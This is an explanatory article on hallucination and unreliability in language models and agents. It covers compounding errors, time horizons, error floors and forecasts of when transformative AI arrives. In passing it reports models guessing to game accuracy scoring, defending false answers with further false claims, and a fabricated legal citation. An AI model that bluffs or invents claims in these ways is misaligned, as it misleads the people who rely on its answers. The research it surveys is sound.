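# Hallucination and unreliability as a possible limit on the usefulness of language models

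## What hallucination and reliability mean, and how they bear on AI timelines

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. They write with the same fluency whether or not the content is true. Developers also build agents, which are language models that act through tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps. Agents still fail at tasks they have completed before.

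Some AI forecasters expect errors to remain a lasting limit on unsupervised work, while others expect them to diminish as models improve. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "hallucination", "error" and "unreliability" refer to different failings, and a developer can reduce one without reducing the others.

### Hallucination, abstention and accuracy

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

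Many failures are not hallucinations. A misspelt word is an error but not a false claim, and an agent that deletes the wrong file has failed without stating anything.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. Accuracy is the share of questions or tasks a system gets right, with one attempt at each. When a blank scores the same as a mistake, a system can raise its accuracy by guessing instead of abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model was slightly more accurate overall, but the newer one was right on 46% of the questions it answered, against 24% for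 o4-mini.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, blame accuracy scoring for much of the hallucination in language models. Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who select models by accuracy end up with models that guess.

### Reliability, and what a nine is

Reliability is how dependably a system performs, which nobody can observe from a single attempt. Two buses that each run late one working day in five are equally accurate, but if one is late every Friday and the other on no particular day, a commuter can plan around only the first.

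Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields with formal safety certification, and split it into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result on repeated runs. Robustness means holding up under small changes, so that "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" lead to the same action. Predictability means a system's stated confidence is a fair guide to when it will fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, means failures are mild when they occur.

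Predictability has two components, calibration and discrimination. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success, so that it completes 80% of the jobs it rates at 80%. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

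Engineers count success rates in nines. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Kevin Kelly gives the example of website uptime on his blog, The Technium. A website with 99.9% uptime is down for almost nine hours a year, while one with 99.99% uptime is down for 53 minutes. Kelly argues that the extra nine takes new equipment, new monitoring and a new way of organising the company, because more of what produced the last nine won't produce the next.

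### How errors compound

Small failure rates matter because long jobs contain many steps. VentureBeat, a technology news site, lists the stages of a typical office workflow for an agent: interpret the request, fetch background material, plan, call one or more tools, validate, format, keep a log. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and every step must succeed, then

success of the whole job = *p*ⁿ

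If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the job to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed 99.99% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A job ten times as long needs one more nine per step to keep the same chance of success.

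The formula rests on two assumptions, and neither holds exactly. One is that errors are independent, meaning that a failure in one place doesn't make failures elsewhere more or less likely. In practice, errors cluster. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of measurements by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives an example. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. At the same average success rate per step, clustering makes an agent more likely to complete the whole job. An agent that fails at every step in one job out of 100 and at no step in the other 99 still averages 99% success per step, but it completes 99% of its 100-step jobs rather than the 37% the formula gives.

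The other assumption is that one wrong step ruins the job. People often notice a mistake and go back to fix it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with further false claims, which the researchers call snowballing. In separate tests, though, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%. If an agent caught and repaired 87% of its mistakes as it went, a 1% failure rate per step would drop to 0.13%, and the 100-step job would succeed 88% of the time. That estimate is generous, since recognising an error when asked is easier than stopping in the middle of a task to fix it.

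So 37% is probably too low for an agent that actually succeeds at 99% of steps. But it could be too high, because the formula assumes a constant hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far), and that rate would rise for an agent that loses track of its earlier work. Only measurements on long tasks can show whether the estimate is too low or too high.

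### Time horizons and timelines

Counting steps is arbitrary, so METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR timed people on software tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, was about five times shorter in this data. METR publishes no 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to look similar, though nobody has measured it. Because the horizon is in human time, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for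 two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model can do any two-hour job, since the tasks are mostly self-contained software work with automatic scoring.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks where success takes judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

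A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive, in this case transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. One common method is to extend a trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025. A working month is 167 hours, about 200 times as long. If the trend continues, models would reach that horizon after between seven and eight doublings, or about four and a half years, in 2029. Kwa and colleagues' own range ran from late 2028 to early 2031. AI that can do month-long software tasks would not by itself amount to a transformed economy, so a forecaster has to add assumptions about other kinds of work and about how fast firms adopt the technology.

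The forecast date depends on the success rate the forecaster requires. If the horizon at a stricter success rate is five times shorter, it reaches a given length a little over two doublings later, or about 16 months if horizons double every seven months. The delay stays constant if the horizon remains five times shorter, and grows only if horizons lengthen more slowly at the stricter rate than at the lenient one.

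### The argument for longer timelines

Put as premises, the argument that unreliability should lengthen timelines runs like this:

1. Error rates stop falling, or fall slowly.
2. Valuable autonomous work needs very low error rates.
3. Checking cannot make up the difference.
4. So transformative AI comes later than capability trends suggest.

Most of the dispute is over the first premise. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on two sets of agent tasks, five times per task. Accuracy rose fast over those two years, but the study's overall reliability score rose only a little. The researchers concede that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Several disputed questions bear on this premise: whether some minimum rate of hallucination is mathematically unavoidable, whether reasoning models (which developers train to write out a long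 chain of thought before answering) hallucinate more than their predecessors, and whether agents succeed consistently on the same task. How success falls with longer tasks and stricter standards bears on both premises, because strict standards are hardest to meet on long tasks.

The second premise depends on whether a person checks the system's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that timelines are definitely longer where failure has serious consequences. He included production software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's personal data, but not casual programming, where little is at stake. Testing this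 premise requires knowing how much reliability useful work needs, which will differ from job to job.

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's figures for its own researchers. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. The article also notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. The third premise depends on whether checking and voting (running several attempts and taking the most common answer) can repair such work.

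How far slow reliability gains would push back timelines depends on the argument's last step, which holds only against a forecast that left out errors. A forecast that extrapolates 80% horizons already includes part of the delay, so adding the full delay to it would count that part twice. In a November 2026 post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam claims that a real gap remains. At 80% success, he writes, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The argument also assumes that transforming the economy requires autonomous work. Coding assistants have spread widely with a person reviewing their output, and it is not obvious how far that arrangement could go.

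### Three things called a "ceiling"

A "reliability ceiling" can mean that error rates can't fall below some level, that they fall only slowly, or that the work of checking outputs cancels the gain from using the model. The first two are versions of premise 1, and the third belongs to premise 3.

An error floor is an error rate that a kind of system cannot get below, however large its developers make it. The best-known candidate comes from a 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues. In a simplified setting, a model fresh from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text) should hallucinate on at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The floor applies when a model answers, and OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model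 can abstain. But an agent that abstains leaves its job undone, even though it has stated nothing false.

A slow decline in error rates has no floor. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy called this a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. The compounding formula makes this compatible with an exponential trend in the length of tasks models can complete. Each extra nine per step allows a job ten times as long, and a horizon that doubles every seven months grows tenfold in about 23 months, so it requires one extra nine per step in that time. Karpathy loosely recalled two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, or one every 20 to 30 months. Driving is a different problem and the formula's assumptions are rough, so the match proves little, but it suggests that the argument over a slow decline is about how many months each nine takes.

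The time spent checking a model's work can cancel the time it saves, even while models keep improving. Suppose a job takes a person *T* hours, checking the model's attempt takes *c* hours and catches every failure, and the person redoes failed jobs from scratch. With success rate *s*, the expected time is *c* + (1 − *s*)*T*, which is less than *T* only when *c* is less than *sT*. To save time on a one-hour job, the check must take under 30 minutes at 50% success and under 54 minutes at 90%. Where checking takes almost as long as doing the job, as it may with a contract that could be missing a clause, a better model saves little time until the reviewer can safely skip some of the checks. That requires discrimination, the ability to distinguish doubtful cases from reliable ones, so that the reviewer reads only the doubtful ones. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, Rabanser and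 colleagues found no noticeable improvement in discrimination, and some of the most recent models had become worse at it.

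## The case that unreliability is a lasting limit

People who expect unreliability to last give two reasons. Some think language models have an error rate that they cannot get below, which would mean that developers need a different kind of system. Others expect each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, to take so much work that dependable agents are many years away. In that case, developers would need more time and money.

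### LeCun's drift argument

The best-known argument for a floor on error rates comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup building an alternative to language models.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on the text so far, including whatever the model has already written. Engineers call models of this kind autoregressive. On a slide for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) used *e* for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

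P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

This is the compounding formula for long jobs, with tokens in place of steps. LeCun wrote on the same slide that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a podcast interview that month, published by Lex Fridman as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he described the process as an exponential drift away from reasonable answers. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculated how fast the drift would be. If *e* is 1%, the chance that the whole answer is correct halves about every 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words. If *e* is 0.1%, it halves about every 700 tokens, or about a page.

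But the formula sets no lower limit on *e*. LeCun accepts that training can reduce *e*, and claims only that it can't eliminate the problem. Each time developers halve *e*, a model can write about twice as much with the same chance of success. With *e* at 0.007%, a model would have about a 50% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. So a model with a fixed error rate must eventually fail, but the length models can write before failing could keep growing for years as developers reduce that rate.

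### Models that correct themselves

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that *e* is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model can't recover from an error. LeCun had already told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption". When he showed the formula again at New York University in September 2025, he included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

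Of the three assumptions, the one about recovery matters most. Patel remarked to Karpathy that models seem most intelligent to him when they notice that they have gone wrong and back up. Miranda suggests treating such a model as a system that moves between two states, on track and off track. Suppose that it leaves the track with probability *e* at each step and gets back with probability *r*. Over a long answer, the chance of being on track settles at

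*r* / (*e* + *r*)

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that is 91%, however long the answer gets. Under LeCun's assumptions *r* is zero, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is about 0.004%. LeCun's figure is the chance that every token is right, while the recovery figure is the chance that the system ends up right. The end is usually what counts for a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Miranda offers recovery as a hypothesis to test and reports no measurements.

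An agent can't undo some mistakes by thinking again, such as emailing the wrong customer or wiping a disk. LeCun's formula still applies to these errors, with *e* replaced by the much smaller chance of an irreversible error. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and 1% of those errors are irreversible, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an irreversible error. The drift argument then depends much more on what developers allow agents to do without asking than on how the models generate text.

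People who shared LeCun's worry used to doubt that models could learn to recover from their own mistakes at all. A model that learns by imitating good text rarely sees how to get back from a bad sentence of its own, and teaching it by example would take an enormous collection of model mistakes, each corrected by a person. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours those that succeed, avoids the need for such a collection because the model produces its own mistakes and is rewarded when it recovers from them. It works most easily where a computer can score the attempt. LeCun notes in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a system can run programs and check proofs for itself, but more often a person has to judge the answer.

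### Questions outside the training data

LeCun has another argument for a floor on error rates that doesn't depend on errors being independent. He told Fridman that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, because people ask similar things. The remaining questions are too varied for any training set to cover, and the model may answer them with nonsense. His example was a question that a model answers well in English but badly when someone replaces a few words with their equivalents in another language.

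Suppose 80% of the questions a model gets are familiar, and it fails on 1% of those and half of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 10.8%. If developers cut the failure rate on familiar questions tenfold, the overall rate falls only to 10.1%. More of the same training would hardly help, and the model would seem to have hit a floor at around 10%.

Whether that happens depends on how well models handle questions unlike those they were trained on. LeCun describes a system that ends up as "a giant lookup table". If models instead learn general skills, progress on familiar questions carries over to the tail and the floor falls. Fridman asked him what fraction of the prompts people are likely to write would break a model. LeCun replied that the tail is very long, but he gave no figure for how often people's questions fall in it, and the size of the floor depends on that figure.

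LeCun said in a lecture at Brown University that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026). In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he calls prediction of consequences "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable". A world model, in his sense, predicts the state that would follow from the present state and a possible action. A system with one can try out plans internally and choose the plan that reaches the goal.

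Reasoning models complicate this claim. In 2024 LeCun told Fridman that language models use the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question, and that systems able to plan their answers would have an "extremely different" blueprint from autoregressive models. Reasoning models, which arrived later that year, use more computation on harder problems by writing longer chains of thought, but they still write one token at a time. LeCun told Gamble that chain of thought is a very inefficient way of approximating reasoning. He may be right, but a company with enough computing power can still use an inefficient method, and inefficiency doesn't set a minimum error rate.

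World models may also drift. A system that plans 50 actions ahead has to predict each state from the one before, so its errors can build up. LeCun told Manyika that his answer is a hierarchy in which the higher levels drop detail to predict further ahead.

### Marcus and the missing record of facts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has made a related argument since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He argues that a neural network that learns statistical patterns learns which words tend to go together but, unlike a database, keeps no separate record of facts about each person or thing that it can look up and change. When a model writes about someone obscure, it fills the gaps with details that would suit similar people. One of Marcus's favourite examples is a chatbot's false claim that he kept a pet chicken called Henrietta.

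In a 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Gary Marcus used chess as an example. Language models can recite the rules, and their training data contains a great many games, but they sometimes make illegal moves. Marcus argues that this happens because they don't reliably keep track of where the pieces are.

Models seem to have some information about what is true. The OpenAI model that abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions got a far larger share of its answers right than the model that answered nearly everything, so it must have had some indication of which guesses were good. This indication still falls far short of a record that the model could check, and Marcus could fairly object that more than half of the model's answers were wrong.

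Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbolic software, which applies explicit facts and rules exactly. In July 2025 he argued that the most advanced models were already moving toward this approach, because some of the gains in OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 came from running code.

### What a floor would predict

If unreliability has a floor, models should keep improving on familiar tasks while still failing on unfamiliar ones in ways that more training of the same kind doesn't fix. LeCun told Gamble that for everyday tasks that need common sense and planning, language models on their own are "just never going to get there".

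He told Manyika that there is no question in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Marcus also expects better systems, built on a different design. Some researchers look to mathematical theorems for a stricter limit, one that would apply whatever the training data.

LeCun still concludes that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026 (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He now has a commercial stake in that view. But he has narrowed the claim, adding the independence assumption to his formula and conceding to Gamble that language models work for coding and mathematics. He attributes this to reasoning in those fields consisting of symbol manipulation. Another possible explanation is that both fields have easy automatic checks.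 If LeCun is right, the gains should stop at the edge of symbolic work, whereas if the checks are responsible, the gains should spread to any field where someone can build a good test.

Limiting the claim to "pure" LLMs also weakens the floor as a reason for longer timelines. LeCun told Manyika that systems in which a language model proposes many answers and a separate network picks the best are "no longer pure LLMs". Marcus similarly treats a model that runs code as a hybrid. Neither would be proved wrong if such a system turned out to be reliable. But companies already sell models that run code and search over answers, so a floor that applies only to bare language models would delay transformative AI very little.

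### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy takes the opposite view of the underlying problem, and told Patel that the difficulties with agents are "tractable". He still expects slow progress, because he has seen it in self-driving. In about 2014 he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car and thought a product was very close. By his account, self-driving still wasn't finished in 2025, three years after he left Tesla. Demonstrations no longer impress him, because a system that works 90% of the time has reached only the first "nine" of reliability, with 99% and 99.9% still ahead.

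Karpathy's march of nines assumes that each nine takes the same amount of work *w*, so after total work *W* the failure rate is 10^(−*W*/*w*). Going from 90% to 99% success removes nine failures in every hundred attempts, while going from 99% to 99.9% takes the same work and removes fewer than one. Progress seems to stall on a chart of accuracy, although the failure rate falls tenfold each time. The rule is less pessimistic than it sounds, since it describes steady exponential improvement.

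The rule is also about work rather than time. If companies put in more researchers and computing power each year, each nine should arrive sooner than the one before. Patel said in the interview that the industry's current construction plans would multiply available computing power tenfold within a year or two. Tesla's pace is therefore a weak guide to how fast language models will gain nines, unless the models prove harder to improve than cars.

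Patel raised this question too, suggesting that much of the decade spent on self-driving went to basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide with almost no extra work. Putting a model into a new job, he said, might therefore be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't persuaded, saying that models are still fallible and have many gaps, and that he doesn't see "magical generalization" straight out of the box. He did agree that software is far easier to change than anything physical.

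The comparison with driving can also understate the problem. Patel supposed that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. A coding agent that was as reliable per unit of work would fail much more often, because it writes constantly and would finish seven years' worth of work far sooner. Karpathy added that software covers many more kinds of task than driving, so there is more to get right.

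He predicted that agents would need about a decade before they could work like an employee or an intern, so he expected a delay rather than a permanent limit. He described the figure as intuition from some 15 years in the field, and it also covers intelligence, the use of images and sound, operating a computer, and memory, as well as reliability. He has since become more positive about coding. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work" as employees. In February 2026 he wrote on X that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically did now, partly because they had become more coherent on long tasks. Programmers can often test the result, so his change of mind is weaker evidence about work that nobody can check automatically.

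### Three to five nines

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and their colleague Stephan Rabanser make a similar argument in *New Paper*, a blog post on their study of agents. They write that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach it.

The threshold applies to agents whose failures are unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues think that at three to five nines, failures would be so rare that their unpredictability would stop mattering. An agent that could flag the jobs it was unsure about for a person would therefore need fewer nines. Rabanser and colleagues don't derive the range, and the right figure will vary from job to job.

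They also consider how they could be wrong. Choosing the measures took judgment, so they fixed the list before running the experiments to keep their expectation of slow progress from influencing it. Reliability could also be improving quickly, just not as quickly as accuracy. If their reliability scores kept rising in a straight line, agents would score 100% in about three years. They reject that projection because, like Karpathy, they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

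Under that assumption, an agent that is 90% reliable needs two more nines to reach 99.9% and four more to reach 99.999%. Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies 20 to 30 months per nine, so two more would take between three and five years, and four more between seven and ten. These figures are only as good as the analogy with driving, but they show that the argument implies a delay rather than a permanent limit, and that the length of the delay varies a lot with the threshold.

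The Princeton group has so far kept to its position. The post covered 14 models released over 18 months, and adding models from mid 2026 didn't change the finding that reliability lags accuracy. The group calls its findings tentative and leaves open whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, will improve every aspect of reliability together or developers will have to work on each one separately. If general methods are enough, further nines of reliability could come much faster than the group expects.

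### Agents that don't learn on the job

Errors might also persist, particularly late in long tasks, if agents cannot learn as they work. A new employee who misunderstands a client in the first week usually understands them better by the fourth. Karpathy told Patel that agents lack this ability, which researchers call continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

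A language model keeps information in its weights and its context window. Training compresses a huge amount of text into the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and Karpathy calls the result a "hazy recollection" of the internet. The context window holds what a user or tool supplies during a task. The model can consult this text directly, and Karpathy compares it to working memory. Patel estimated that Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, about 35 million times as much. An agent can therefore use what it has just read very well. But normal use doesn't change the weights, so when the context window fills up or the task ends, the agent loses whatever it hasn't written down.

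This predicts that a person's hazard rate, or chance of making a mistake at each step, should fall as they get to know a project, while an agent's should fall less, or even rise as its context fills with old attempts and a misunderstanding from the first hour goes uncorrected. Extra training could make the agent better at every step without making it improve over the course of a project as a person does.

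Agents can keep notes, and developers can give them files to read at the start of each session. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's wish to have invoices in euros, but less well for judgment, such as a sense of which proposals the client will ignore. How much of the problem notes can solve probably depends on how much of a job people can write down.

Patel takes the missing ability as a reason to doubt short timelines. He argues that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do what people can) is not imminent unless models soon learn on the job in a self-directed way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, has moved towards the same view. In November 2025 he told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models generalise far worse than people do. He described the goal as something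 like a brilliant 15-year-old who doesn't know a job yet but can learn it very quickly, and he expects researchers to reach it in 5 to 20 years.

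## The case that errors fall as models improve

Many researchers expect errors to keep falling, and their main evidence is the growth of time horizons. An agent can finish longer tasks only if it goes longer without a mistake that ruins the job, so on this view a longer horizon shows that the agent has become more reliable.

### Why horizons have grown

The revised version of METR's paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to improvements in reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

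A comparison of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, found that GPT-4 failed in 12 of its runs because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. In one coding exercise, a version of GPT-4 put a stray backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix it and gave up. A later Claude model also made a mess of a file, but eventually rewrote it from scratch. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting work it hadn't checked, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's.

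Recovery also seems to depend on whether a model reasons before it acts. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned first.

### From doublings to nines

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model that turns horizon growth into a rate of progress in nines. He assumed a constant hazard rate, which means that an agent has the same chance of failing in each hour of work, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that rate is *λ*, then

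success on a task of length *t* = e^(−*λt*)

and the 50% horizon is about 0.69/*λ*. Halving *λ* doubles the 50% horizon, and it doubles the 80% and 99% horizons too. It also roughly halves the failure rate on any task that the agent already completes most of the time. One nine is a tenfold cut in failures, so it takes about 3.3 doublings (2^3.3 ≈ 10).

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, doubling every three and a half months. If they doubled every four months instead, adding one nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in the failure rate) would take about 13 months. The table shows what would happen to an agent that starts with a 50% horizon of eight hours.

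| Months from start | 50% horizon | Failures on one-hour tasks | Failures on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 8.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4.2% | 29% |
| 8 | 32 hours | 2.1% | 16% |
| 12 | 64 hours | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| 13 | 80 hours | 0.9% | 6.7% |

On one-hour tasks, the agent's failure rate falls almost exactly tenfold in 13 months. It falls a little more slowly on eight-hour tasks, because the rule of thumb works only once failures are uncommon.

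This is much faster than Karpathy's experience at Tesla, which implied 20 to 30 months per nine. An agent that is 90% reliable would reach 99.9% in a little over two years rather than three to five, and 99.999% in about four and a half years rather than seven to ten. These dates depend more on the pace of improvement than on the exact horizon of any one model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which at four months per doubling delays the dates by little more than a month. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, progress would be about as slow as Karpathy's.

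Ord also calculated that, with a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine of reliability adds about two years. With a four-month doubling time, the 99% horizon trails by about two years, and each further nine adds about 13 months.

### What the conversion assumes

The conversion assumes that failure is equally likely at every stage of a task. Ord found that this assumption fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, though he judged the fit by eye and called the result suggestive. The conversion also assumes that an hour of one task is as risky as an hour of another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, found that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between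 2 and 30 minutes.

A further assumption is that the failure rate falls at the same pace on short tasks as on long ones. An agent might keep learning to do longer jobs while still failing on 2% of short ones because it misreads the instructions. Its 50% horizon would grow, but it would never reach 99% success on tasks of any length. The 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same pace, every 207 and 204 days according to Kwa and colleagues, which is evidence against this scenario. But METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve with only two parameters, which can't fit its top and bottom separately. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *George Adams's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, calls the 80% figures "kind of fake". The matching trends are therefore weaker evidence about high success rates than they seem.

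In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's graph shows only 50% success. He notes that the 80% version has the same general shape but is much lower. This does little to weaken the case that errors will fall, because a lower curve that rises at the same speed is only a fixed number of months behind. It is harder to answer his other objection, that METR's longest tasks take a day or two, while a software engineer may oversee a project for months or years.

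Horizon growth also seems to extend to messier problems. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a limited budget. Each additional kind lowered success by about eight percentage points, but between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group. This is good evidence against a plateau, although no task scored above 8 out of 16, and the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

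Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why people still write their own emails if models can handle hour-long tasks. It cites unreliability, but also that the length of task models can handle differs a lot between fields and that real tasks are hard to separate from one another. Reliability gains on software tasks don't guarantee the same gains elsewhere.

### Tests that reward guessing

Hallucination may be easier to fix than agents' mistakes if Kalai and colleagues are right that much of it comes from accuracy scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so if scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lose almost a point on average.

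OpenAI's "straightforward fix" is to penalise confident errors more than uncertainty and give some credit for admitting doubt. Some school exams have long used negative marking for the same purpose. The company also argues that admitting ignorance doesn't require a more capable model. A small model that has learned no Māori can say so, whereas one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

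OpenAI says a few new tests for honesty would achieve little while hundreds of widely used tests still reward guessing. A developer that trained its models to abstain when unsure would fall in the rankings unless the rankings changed too. But developers control their own training, and OpenAI has already shown that it can produce a model that guesses much less.

Better scoring answers people who think hallucination is built into language models, but it wouldn't make a model know more.

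### People make mistakes too

Unreliability would be a weaker reason to expect slow progress if people were just as unreliable. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said he suspected that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans" but in more surprising ways. He was arguing that hallucinations don't limit Anthropic's path to AGI, according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana as *AI models hallucinate less than humans*.

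Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that Amodei cited internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat people on structured factual quizzes. He accepted that models still make errors on open-ended questions, and complained that the industry has no standard definition of hallucination, which makes it hard to measure.

His remark drew objections, and Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans* pointed out that it is hard to confirm. Business Today reported it alongside a case in which Claude had produced a false citation in a legal filing in Anthropic's dispute with music publishers, and the company's lawyers had to apologise. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a bolder claim when he told CNBC that AI was "no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates,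 apparently hallucinating himself* called that factually incorrect and described hallucination as a structural problem of language models.

Amodei's qualification about surprising errors may matter more than the error rate, because a model could make fewer errors than a person and still cause more trouble. Offices have long designed their checks around the mistakes people make. A senior lawyer reviewing a junior's work expects a wrong page number or a misread judgment, and may not think to check whether the case exists. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same errors, so a second copy is a poorer check than a second person.

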